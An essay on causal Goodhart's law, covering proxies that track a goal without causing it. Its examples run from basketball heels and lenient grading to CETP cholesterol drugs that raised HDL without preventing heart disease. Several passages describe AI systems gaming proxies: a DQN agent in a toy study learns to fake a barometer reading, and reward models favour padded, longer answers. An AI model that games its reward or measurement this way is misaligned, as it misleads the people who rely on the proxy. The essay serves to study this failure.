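# Optimizing a proxy that is only correlated with the goal: wasted effort or active harm?

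## What goes wrong when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, warning that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

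*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the law with wedding rings. Couples buy rings shortly before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales in one year partly predict births in the next. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples could still marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so births would continue. Ring sales and births were correlated because couples' plans drove both, and the restriction doesn't change those plans.

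The goal, V, is what someone really wants, such as health or learning. The proxy, U, is what they measure and optimize instead. People use proxies for good reasons. A school cannot observe learning directly but can count marks, and a doctor can read a blood test years before knowing whether the patient will have a heart attack. However, a proxy can track a goal closely without having any effect on it.

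### Correlation, selection and intervention

There are two simple ways a proxy can correlate with the goal without causing it. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "causes", and C is a common cause, a third factor that raises both the proxy and the goal.

V → U (the goal causes the proxy)

V ← C → U (a common cause raises both)

The goal can cause the proxy. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a post by Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and takes up the sport. Height helps people play well, but practice does not make them taller. The proxy and the goal can also share a common cause. The standard illustration is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from a 1969 work by Jeffrey. Falling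 air pressure lowers the mercury and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm, so the mercury predicts the storm without causing it.

Whether such a proxy misleads depends on how a person gets a high value of it. Selection means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value, without changing them. Intervention means acting to change a case's proxy value. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem in which both are possible. A simulated dog wants to wear its coat in the rain and leave it off in the sun. It cannot see the air pressure, but it can see a barometer with a button that sets the reading to high. The barometer shows the pressure correctly nine times in ten, and the pressure correctly predicts the next period's weather at the same rate.

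In the simplest version, high and low pressure are equally likely each time. When the barometer reads high without interference, sun follows with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. When it reads high because the dog pressed the button, sun follows 50% of the time, the same as the overall rate. In the diagram, pressing the button deletes the arrow from the pressure to the reading. In this account of intervention, which Ashton takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an action that fixes a variable removes every arrow into it, so the variable no longer carries information about its former causes.

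### Garrabrant's definition and his test

Garrabrant calls this failure causal Goodhart. He writes that when the correlation between proxy and goal is not causal, intervening on the proxy may fail to intervene on the goal. Specifically, raising the proxy through a mechanism that does not involve the goal will not raise the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Garrabrant's definition leaves open whether the goal stays the same or falls.

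Garrabrant also offers a test for telling causal Goodhart from the other three types in his taxonomy. Causal Goodhart disappears if one only samples cases with a high proxy value. The dog that waits for a high reading gets its 82%. Similarly, an engineer who picks the best of several algorithms by their scores on test inputs does not change how any of them performs, so she need not worry about causal Goodhart. The other three types can still affect her results, because they can occur without any intervention.

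- Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that comes from picking the highest scores, because the highest scorers usually owe part of their score to noise.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high proxy values turn up only in conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the correlation.
- Adversarial Goodhart is the work of other agents, who learn which proxy counts and bend it to purposes of their own.

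Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the types tend to appear one after another as optimization power increases, with the causal type after the regressional and before the extremal and adversarial types.

Whether a Goodhart effect is causal depends on what a person does, not on what she believes. According to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a regulator (their word for whoever is optimizing) who has the causal diagram wrong but only selects among existing options can make regressional or extremal effects worse, but cannot produce a causal one.

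### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant then separate causal Goodhart into cases according to where the intervention lands. They call the proxy a metric.

In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades. This doesn't affect how much the pupils have learned, but it makes the grades useless as a measure of learning, or less useful if the teacher changes only some of them. It could also cause further harm, because somebody may act on the unreliable measure, like the dog that goes out without its coat after pressing a button that has no effect on the weather.

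An intermediary intervention changes a variable X that lies between the goal V and the proxy U in the causal chain V → X → U. Suppose that a pupil's knowledge (V) determines the answers she writes (X), and the answers determine her mark (U). If a teacher dictates answers during the examination, the pupil's mark goes up, but her knowledge does not change, and the two become independent. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this kind of intervention need not affect the goal at all.

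Intervening on a common cause of the proxy and the goal affects both, unlike intervening on the proxy alone. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests with correlated scores and a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skill. Scores on both tests may well rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall, because pupils now differ less in a skill that helped the same pupils do well on both.

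An intervention can greatly improve the goal while eliminating its correlation with the metric. Suppose the metric is U = C + e₁ and the goal is V = C + e₂, where C and the two error terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between U and V is then ½. If the teacher brings C up to 3 for every pupil, the average of V rises from 0 to 3. The correlation drops to zero because only the unrelated errors still vary, so U no longer helps predict which pupils have a higher V.

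Here the joint paper's definition is wider than Garrabrant's own. For Manheim and Garrabrant, a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimization collapses the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, so the case of the trained pupils counts even though the intervention did what the teacher wanted. They state that the overall outcome need not be worse than with no optimization, but warn that a more extreme intervention may do less good than a moderate one, and that further selection on the weakened metric can be counterproductive.

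The wider definition also doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses an initially correct model of wind speeds to build windmills, but builds so many in one area that they alter the wind. In Manheim's follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, people kill birds because birds eat crops, although the birds also eat other pests. Killing the birds changes the system that produced the correlation, and the harvest may end up smaller than if everyone had left them alone.

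So a broken correlation and a damaged goal are separate events, and one is poor evidence of the other. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove as much for selection. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, and they model optimization as keeping only the cases whose proxy value exceeds a threshold m, which then rises without limit. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and if the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal among the surviving cases grows like

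(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

while the correlation between goal and proxy shrinks towards zero. With an independent error that has half the variance of the goal, the expected goal rises by two thirds of a point for every point on the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. They also construct a strong version, in which huge errors are fairly common and tend to come with small values of the goal. In that case raising the threshold drives the expected goal down towards its minimum. Neither result covers an action that changes the proxy, since nothing in the model intervenes on anything. But they do show why the cost has to be read off the goal itself.

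Garrabrant's narrower definition of causal Goodhart is more useful here. It is the failure in which someone raises a proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, and the goal does not rise. By this definition, intervening on a common cause that raises both the proxy and the goal is a success, though it has a drawback.

### The team in high heels

Even the narrow definition leaves open whether optimizing the proxy only wastes effort or does active harm. A reader of Garrabrant's original post gave a made-up example in which a college basketball team in the early 1900s notices that tall players are better and buys high-heeled shoes for the whole squad. The players become taller, but they are also slower and get more foot injuries.

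The shoes cause two separate problems. First, they add height without adding any of the skill that went with height in the players the team had observed. (Height does help a player directly, as Garrabrant points out, so a few inches of heel might add a little useful reach.) If this were the only problem, the team would play about as well as before, and would have lost only the price of the shoes and whatever better use it had for the money. Second, the heels injure players by affecting their feet, which also affects how they play. The added height doesn't cause these injuries, since a tall hat would increase a player's measured height by the same amount without injuring anyone.

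The heels do not help the team because the proxy does not cause the goal, but they hurt because of their other effects. Compared with doing nothing, wearing hats only wastes the team's effort, while wearing heels leaves the team worse off. Whether people or training algorithms usually waste effort or do harm when they optimize a proxy that does not cause the goal is an empirical question, which the definition of causal Goodhart cannot settle.

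### The search for an AI example

When Garrabrant first set out his four types, he could not think of a good AI example of the causal type. He wrote that most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid the error. Even the human examples, such as eating caviar to become rich, mostly struck him as obnoxious. Manheim, who was more concerned, argues in his essay that the mistake was absent from deployed systems because humans who understood the causes at work usually chose the actions available to the system. He expected it to appear once AI systems could interact freely with complex environments, and not in limited tests beforehand.

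Ashton's dog example shows that a standard learning algorithm can make this error even in a very small world. He trained two algorithms ten times each with the air pressure hidden. The dog earned 8 points for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for wearing one in the rain, lost 8 for either mistake, and lost 1 for each period spent indoors, whether waiting or pressing the button. One algorithm, A2C, learns only from the behaviour it is currently following. In every run it found the best strategy, which was to wait for a high reading and then go out without the coat, and it averaged 4.15 points. The other, DQN, learns from a stored pool of past experience. In all ten runs it settled on pressing the button whenever the barometer was low and then going out without the coat, and it averaged 2.05. By Ashton's probabilities, a dog that never pressed the button and simply chose whether to wear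 the coat based on the reading would average about 3.5, so pressing the button was worse than leaving the barometer alone. Ashton suspects the cause is the stored pool, which doesn't record whether the dog had pressed the button, so the rewards that follow real high readings are mixed with the poor ones that follow faked readings.

The example closest to current practice is answer length. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments to score answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical in which length and quality correlate because informative answers tend to be both long and good. The reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimizing against it yields longer answers that are no better. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)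 simulates the same problem. A hidden factor, user engagement, raises both the quality and the length of an answer, but human preference depends only on quality. The reward model receives an exact measure of length but only a noisy measure of quality, so it gives length some weight of its own. Padding an answer then raises its reward by that weight multiplied by the added length.

Padding in this simulation can only be wasteful, because the equations don't allow extra length to make an answer worse. For real readers, it may also make answers worse. The 2022 hypothetical also doesn't fit Garrabrant's test well, because it describes the optimization as selection. If a developer picked the longest answers from an existing set, and informativeness made answers both longer and better, then the picked answers should be better on average. They would fail to improve only if something had lengthened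 them without adding information, so the hypothetical is an example of causal Goodhart only to the extent that training on a reward changes answers instead of choosing among them.

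## How can wasted effort be told apart from active harm?

We can call the tall hats a waste and the high heels a harm only by comparing the team with a baseline, and two baselines are useful. The first is how well the goal would have been met if nobody had done anything about the proxy. The second is how well it would have been met if the same effort had gone to its best other use. A result below the first baseline is active harm. A result at or above the first baseline but below the second is a lost opportunity.

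Because people are usually doing something already, "nothing done" here means that nobody acts on the proxy and all effort stays where it was. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from what they describe as the most widely accepted account of harm, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They add that complete inaction is often an unnatural comparison. It makes more sense to compare a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent doctor's decisions with standard clinical practice, so they measure harm against a default action that the analyst has to specify. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also makes the choice explicit, by building a default level of utility into its causal models. When a school moves lessons from ordinary teaching to test practice, the sensible default is the old timetable rather than no lessons.

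### The accounting sum

Three things can move the goal away from the nothing-done baseline:

change in the goal = effect passing through the proxy + side effect of the action − value of displaced effort

The effect through the proxy is how much the goal gains because the proxy is higher. The side effect is how much the action helps or harms the goal by other routes. Displaced effort is effort that served the goal until someone moved it to the proxy, and its value is what it would have kept contributing to the goal. In causal Goodhart, the effect through the proxy is zero, but the side effect and the displaced effort can be any size.

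Suppose an hour of real teaching adds 0.5 points to a pupil's learning, while an hour of test drill raises her marks but adds nothing to her learning. Her teacher spends ten hours on drill. The effect on her learning depends on how those hours were used before, and on whether the drill also teaches a bad habit, such as guessing from the form of the question, that reduces her learning by 0.2 points an hour.

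| The ten hours of drill | Through the proxy | Side effect | Displaced effort | Change in learning | Gap to ten hours of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle hours, harmless drill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Teaching hours, harmless drill | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Idle hours, bad habit | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −7 |
| Teaching hours, bad habit | 0 | −2 | 5 | −7 | −7 |

Harmless drill in idle hours is a lost opportunity, and the other three cases are active harm. The pupil's marks could rise by the same amount in all four, so nobody can tell the cases apart from her marks. The gap between drill and ten hours of teaching doesn't distinguish lost opportunity from harm either, because it is 5 points for harmless drill whether or not the hours were idle. If they were idle, the pupil knows as much as she would have without the drill, and otherwise she knows less.

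The same method works when there is a good side effect. If the drill happened to teach something worth 0.1 points an hour, ten hours of drill taken from idle time would leave the pupil 1 point better off, while ten hours taken from lessons would leave her 4 points worse off. Replacing lessons with the drill would do no harm only if the drill taught at least as much as the lessons. In other settings, the side effect matters more than the displaced effort. Taking a pill to improve a blood test, for example, uses very little time. Economists have theories of when measured work replaces idle time and when it replaces useful work.

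The starting point also matters for proxies that do cause the goal. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* observes that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimizing a proxy is worse than not optimizing at all. Its example is the old story of a Soviet nail factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made. More nails are worth more, other things being equal, so the proxy's own effect on the goal is positive. If the factory has been making giant, useless nails, a smaller mould lets it make more nails of a more useful size. Harm becomes possible once the factory has made every improvement that involves no trade-off, because making more nails then requires making them worse in size or strength.

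An exchange of comments below the essay reduces this to two quantities, x and y. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and resources limit x² + y² to at most 2. Someone who starts from x = y = 0 and maximizes x ends at x = √2 and y = 0, which raises the goal from 0 to about 1.4. Someone who starts from the best point, x = y = 1, and maximizes x ends at the same place, but lowers the goal from 2 to about 1.4. Whether optimizing the proxy produces a gain or active harm therefore depends here on the starting point.

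The sum gives an average over everyone affected, which can hide harm to some of them. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so again 80% survive. The treatments have the same average effect, but half of the people killed by the second would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected size of the losses against the default, counting gains as zero, and its benefit as the expected size of the gains, counting losses as zero. They prove that

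average change = expected benefit − expected harm

The average effect is the share of people helped minus the share harmed, which is 0.3 − 0 for the safer treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the more dangerous one, or 0.3 in both cases. Similarly, a drill that left average learning unchanged could have helped half the class and set the other half back. Outcome statistics alone cannot rule this out, because nobody observes the same pupil both with and without the drill.

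### Two ways of raising grades

Teachers who mark leniently raise grades directly, and this can reduce learning. Manheim and Garrabrant treat altered grades as contributing nothing to learning, which suggests that learning would stay the same. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) used high school records from Los Angeles and Maryland to estimate how far each teacher's grades exceeded what pupils' standardized test scores and other characteristics would predict. Pupils whose maths and English teachers were on average one standard deviation more lenient scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on the next year's tests. They were also less likely to finish high school, by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland. A teacher this much more lenient reduces the lifetime earnings of her students by an estimated $213,872 in present value for each year she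 teaches.

Pupils probably learn less because they study less when good grades come easily. The loss is then a side effect of the lenient standard, since a higher mark does not itself reduce what a pupil knows. Part of the loss may instead come from weaker teaching, because lenient teachers also tended to raise their pupils' test scores less (the correlation was −0.41 in Los Angeles).

Denning and colleagues also measured a narrower kind of leniency, the tendency to pass pupils who would otherwise fail. It had no effect on later test scores, but it raised the share of pupils who finished high school by between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, and in Los Angeles it cut the share held back a year by 1.2 points. Pupils need passing grades to earn the credit required to graduate, so a passing grade does cause graduation. This leniency is therefore not causal Goodhart if the goal is graduation,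 but it is if the goal is learning, which changed by about zero.

So two forms of lenient marking, which the same teacher often uses, had different effects on pupils. Whether grades are a harmful proxy depends on what someone does to raise them and which goal they are supposed to serve.

### The cost to later decisions

Another harm may appear only later, so the sum leaves it out. People use proxies to decide whom to admit, whom to lend to or which teaching method to keep. When someone raises a proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, the proxy usually becomes less informative about the goal, and these decisions get worse even if progress toward the goal hasn't changed.

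Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this cost in isolation. A bank, for example, wants to match each borrower's terms to her true creditworthiness, V, but sees only a score, U. Borrowers know that the score matters and push it up:

U = V + mβγ

Here β is the weight the bank gives the score, γ is the borrower's skill at gaming it, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. Gaming changes the score but not V. The bank's loss is the average squared difference between the terms it gives and the terms V would justify. This loss consists of the error that remains in the best possible estimate of V from U and the further error the bank makes if it doesn't follow that estimate.

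Suppose that V and γ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that m = 1. Before anyone games the score, U equals V, so a naive bank gives the score full weight (β = 1) and expects to make no errors. Borrowers respond, and the loss rises to 1, the same as if the bank had ignored the score and given everybody the same terms. If the bank keeps re-estimating until its weight agrees with the data, it settles on a weight of about 0.68 and a loss of about 0.32. If it instead commits to a weight of about 0.59, the loss falls to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the bank should use the score less than the data seem to justify, since a smaller weight gives borrowers less reason to game it.

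Nobody's creditworthiness changes in any of these cases, but the bank can suffer either a lost opportunity or active harm. A bank that re-estimates never does worse than it would with no score, so it loses only part of the value of an unmanipulated score. A bank that keeps trusting the score can do much worse. If the score is twice as easy to manipulate (m = 2), this bank's loss is 4, four times the loss from ignoring the score.

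The loss comes from differences in gaming ability. If every borrower were equally good at gaming, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the bank could subtract it. Drill likewise distorts pupils' ranking when only some pupils get it, but not when it adds ten marks to every score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about what they would naturally do. It also shows that letting more observers see the behaviour can make it less informative for those already using it. A test that a school used only to find out which pupils needed help could therefore become less useful for that purpose when universities began to ask for the results.

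Decision-makers can avoid some of this loss. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimate how costly it is for people to manipulate each kind of behaviour and choose decision rules that account for the expected manipulation. In a large field experiment in Kenya, their rules outperformed those from standard machine learning methods.

AI developers have run into the same problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks they long used to compare models' coding ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen during training. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended that other developers do the same. Seeing the tasks in training doesn't necessarily make a model worse at programming, but it makes the score a poor guide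 to which model programs better.

### No, weak, strong and benign Goodhart

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law defines useless and harmful optimization in ways that do not quite match the two baselines. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) introduced the model of selection that Majka and El-Mhamdi later extended, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak, and further optimization useless, if the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected cases falls to about zero. If the correlation turns negative, they call the effect strong and further optimization harmful.

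Whether optimizing a proxy wastes effort or does harm depends largely on how common very large errors are. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the error. If large errors are rare enough (an exponential distribution), the expected goal rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off. If they are fairly common (a power law), the expected goal rises and then drops sharply, because the highest proxy values now come from enormous errors, and the goal values in those cases are no better than average.

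However, "harmful" in this scheme means worse than selecting less strictly. In the power-law example, the expected goal eventually returns to 0.5, its value with no optimization, and never falls below it. By the two baselines this is a lost opportunity, because a moderately strict selection would have done better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do give an example of active harm, in which the largest errors are most common where the goal is worst. In that example, the expected goal falls without limit as the selection gets stricter.

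Majka and El-Mhamdi revised the scheme in 2025 to give the expected goal a larger role. The table lists their four classes and compares each with the baseline of doing nothing, which here means picking a case at random.

| Class | Correlation among cases above the threshold | Expected goal as the threshold rises | Compared with a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | Better |
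| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum | Better |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Better, equal or worse |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches its minimum | Worse |

These definitions move the power-law example from strong to weak. It was strong in 2024 because the correlation turned negative, but it is now weak because 0.5 is well above the minimum of 0. The new strong class does mean active harm. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of it, the goal averages 1 across all cases, and for one choice of the error distribution, every tenfold increase in a high threshold cuts the expected goal about a hundredfold.

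The weak class is too broad to separate waste from harm. If a random pick would average 0.5, the class includes both an expected goal that levels off at 0.9 and one that levels off at 0.1, which is worse than picking at random.

A system can get worse with further optimization and still be better than it was at the start, but it is easy to confuse these two baselines. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies the classes to general-purpose AI and describes the strong class as the point where optimizing the proxy becomes "actively harmful", because further optimization lowers the expected goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Out of 100,000 settings, the one with the best measured score achieved 986 on the true goal, while the best setting achieved 56,539. The difference is a large lost opportunity,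 but finding out whether there was also active harm would require comparing 986 with what users would have had without the optimization.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the present level of performance as its baseline for doing nothing, since an agent could reach that level without knowing anything about the goal. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will do catastrophically worse than this baseline unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than the baseline with much less information.

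The four classes describe selection, so they also cannot identify causal Goodhart. Selection has no side effects and displaces no effort, and the goal can only be lower because someone picked a different case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, notes that neither selection nor intervention makes every proxy harmful, and that people need to test a proxy under the kind of pressure they intend to apply.

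An intervention can produce the same statistics as selection. Suppose a school picks half its pupils by lot and drills them, and they take all the top marks as a result. If the drill is harmless and fills idle hours, the top scorers have learned as much on average as everyone else, as in the power-law example. If the drill takes ten hours from their teaching, they have learned 5 points less than the others. The same figures would appear if the school had instead drilled its weakest pupils in their spare time, with no effect on their learning. Returning the hours to teaching would undo real damage where the drill had replaced teaching, but there is no damage to undo where weak pupils were drilled in their spare time, though they might have used that time better.

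## What happened when drugs improved a marker but not the disease?

In a randomized drug trial, researchers assign patients by lot to the drug or a placebo, and both groups keep their usual care. The placebo group shows how patients fare when nobody acts on the marker, whereas nobody knows how much a particular class would have learned without its drill. Taking a pill also displaces very little other effort, so only two terms remain in the accounting sum, the effect that passes through the marker and the side effect.

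A surrogate endpoint is a marker that researchers measure in a trial instead of the outcome patients care about, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks, or tumour growth instead of survival. Surrogates save a great deal of time. *Obicetrapib* (Chang, Laffin and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that measured the cholesterol drug's effect on blood fats in 120 patients treated for eight weeks. The trial testing whether the drug prevents heart attacks and strokes began in 2022, enrolled more than 9,500 patients, and had produced no result by early December 2026.

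A drug can raise a marker that has a positive effect on health and still make health worse, so knowing the direction of both effects is not enough to predict whether the drug will help or harm. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) called this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, and showed that it can occur even with markers that meet the strict statistical criteria earlier researchers had proposed.

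### How the paradox can arise

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traced the paradox to three causes: an opposing direct effect, confounding, and a mismatch between patients.

An opposing direct effect is harm that a drug causes other than through the marker. Suppose a drug raises a marker by 10 points and each point saves 2 patients in every thousand, for a total of 20. If the drug also raises blood pressure, and this kills 50 patients in every thousand, the drug causes 30 more deaths per thousand than it prevents.

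Confounding means that the marker and the outcome share a common cause. A randomized drug trial does not remove confounding between them, because researchers randomly assign the drug, not the marker level. Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail. Over five years, 90% of the robust and 50% of the frail survive, whatever their marker level. The marker is high in 80% of the robust and 20% of the frail. Then 82% of patients with a high marker survive, compared with 58% of the others, yet a drug that gives everybody a high marker leaves overall survival at 70%. Now suppose a high marker also lowers survival by 5 percentage points. Patients with a high marker still survive more often than the others (77% against 58%), but the drug now lowers overall survival from 67.5% to 65%.

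A drug may raise a marker in one group of patients when a higher marker would help only another group. Suppose a drug raises the marker by 10 points in 80% of patients, and each point lowers their survival by 0.1 percentage points. In the other 20%, each point would raise survival by 1 percentage point, but the drug doesn't change their marker. On average, the drug raises the marker by 8 points and each point raises survival by 0.12 percentage points, so multiplying the averages predicts a gain of about 1 percentage point. Survival actually falls by 0.8 percentage points, because the drug raises the marker only in patients for whom a higher marker is harmful.

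These causes call for different remedies. In the blood pressure example, the marker affects health, so a drug with the same effect on the marker but fewer harmful side effects would save lives. In the example of robust and frail patients, no drug that acts only on the marker can help, which is what Garrabrant calls causal Goodhart. Trials of several drugs that change the same marker but have different side effects can show which cause was responsible, which a single failed trial often cannot do.

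### Four drugs that raised HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels in the blood inside particles, mainly low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Heart attacks are more common in people with more LDL cholesterol and less common in people with more HDL cholesterol. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, cite observational studies in which an extra 15 mg/dl of HDL cholesterol was associated with a 22% lower risk of coronary heart disease.

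A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and related particles. In 1990, researchers in Japan described people with mutations that left them with no measurable CETP. These people had very high HDL cholesterol and somewhat low LDL cholesterol. Drug companies then developed CETP inhibitors to produce the same pattern, and four of these drugs reached large trials that measured heart attacks and deaths.

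The table gives the results of the four trials, mainly from Armitage and colleagues' review. ApoB is a protein in LDL and the other particles that clog arteries, so its level indicates how many of those particles are in the blood. The hazard ratio is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, so a value above 1 means a higher rate on the drug.

| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | ApoB | Systolic blood pressure | Patients with an event, drug and placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
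|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +72% | −15% | +5.4 mm Hg | 6.2%, 5.0% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, Dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +27% | 0 | +0.6 mm Hg | 8.3%, 8.0% | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +132% | −19% | +1.2 mm Hg | 12.9%, 12.8% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | +104% | −18% | +0.7 mm Hg | 10.8%, 11.8% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

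Torcetrapib did active harm. The investigators stopped the ILLUMINATE trial early because 93 patients had died on torcetrapib and 59 on placebo, out of about 7,500 in each group. Both groups also took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, so the extra deaths came from adding torcetrapib to ordinary treatment.

The usual explanation is a side effect specific to torcetrapib. The drug raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain sodium and lose potassium, and blood pressure went up. Armitage and colleagues think this rise probably outweighed any benefit from the changes in cholesterol. Rader (2007) adds that aldosterone damages blood vessels directly, and that cardiovascular deaths were more common among patients whose blood salts had changed more. But the blood pressure explanation fits the data badly. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE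 Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. Deaths from causes other than heart disease also increased.

Neither comparison settles the question, because both group patients by their response to the drug, which was not randomly assigned. A frail patient may respond differently from a robust one and be more likely to die for unrelated reasons. The later trials are better evidence. Evacetrapib and anacetrapib, which block the same protein as torcetrapib (CETP), raised HDL cholesterol more than torcetrapib did, and neither increased cardiovascular events. So high HDL cholesterol did not cause torcetrapib's harm, and blocking CETP probably didn't either. The harm came from the particular way torcetrapib raised the measurement, as with the basketball team's heels.

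### Did the extra HDL do anything?

Dalcetrapib gives the cleanest test of whether raising HDL cholesterol protects the heart, because it did so without changing LDL cholesterol or apoB. Armitage and colleagues estimate that if HDL is protective, the drug should have reduced coronary disease by about 11%, assuming a trial of this length could capture about half of the difference in risk seen in observational studies. The trial's confidence interval excludes a benefit that large. They still call the result inconclusive because the investigators stopped the trial early, cholesterol drugs take time to work, and the patients had all had an acute heart problem within the previous three months, a period when changes in blood fats may matter less.

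The evacetrapib trial weakens the case that raising HDL cholesterol prevents coronary disease. The drug raised HDL cholesterol by about 60 mg/dl, a difference that would correspond to roughly 60% less coronary disease in the observational studies. Even a small fraction of that benefit should have been visible among 12,092 patients, but the drug and placebo groups had almost identical numbers of events. Niacin, which raises HDL cholesterol by a different mechanism, also did not significantly reduce major vascular events in a trial of 25,673 patients published in 2014.

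Genetic studies support the trial results. People inherit gene variants roughly at random, so comparing people with and without a variant resembles a lifelong trial. Armitage and colleagues describe a study of more than 150,000 Chinese adults in which CETP gene variants that raised HDL cholesterol without lowering LDL cholesterol had no detectable effect on vascular events. In European populations, variants that raised HDL cholesterol and also lowered LDL cholesterol and apoB were associated with a lower risk. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, add that variants in other genes that change only HDL cholesterol show no association with cardiovascular disease. Their review has ties to the maker of obicetrapib, which promotes the drug as a way to lower LDL, but the independent evidence supports the same conclusion.

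Anacetrapib helped a little. In REVEAL, which ran for about four years, it reduced events by 9%, and nearly all of that reduction appeared after the second year. Chang and colleagues note that the drug did not reduce deaths overall or from cardiovascular causes. According to Armitage and colleagues, the fall in apoB-carrying particles is enough to explain the whole benefit, which would mean that doubling HDL cholesterol contributed little or nothing. If HDL is the proxy, then the benefit was a side effect.

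The same explanation can roughly account for evacetrapib. It lowered apoB by a similar amount, but its trial lasted only about half as long. Armitage and colleagues expected the fall in LDL cholesterol to reduce events by 9%, which they describe as comfortably compatible with the trial. That reduction is a hazard ratio of 0.91, at the very edge of the trial's confidence interval, but the benefit in REVEAL took more than two years to appear.

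CETP inhibitors even distorted the measurement of LDL cholesterol. Laboratories often estimate it with a formula that assumes certain fats in the blood travel in one type of particle. CETP inhibitors change which particles carry which fats, so the assumption fails. Some direct tests also become inaccurate. In REVEAL, one of these tests showed LDL cholesterol falling by 41%, while the reference method, which physically separates the particles, showed a fall of 17%. More than half of the apparent improvement was therefore measurement error.

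Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib were lost opportunities, because patients who took either drug for about two years did no better or worse than those on placebo in any way the trials could detect. Anacetrapib did better than placebo but was hardly better at improving blood fats than ezetimibe, a drug already in routine use. Its maker, Merck, did not apply for approval.

### The fifth drug, and two other markers

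Obicetrapib blocks the same protein, but its developers want it to lower LDL cholesterol. In the eight-week trial described by Chang and colleagues, the 10 mg dose lowered LDL cholesterol by 51%, measured by the reference method, and apoB by about 30%. It also raised HDL cholesterol by 165%, which would have been the drug's main selling point 20 years ago.

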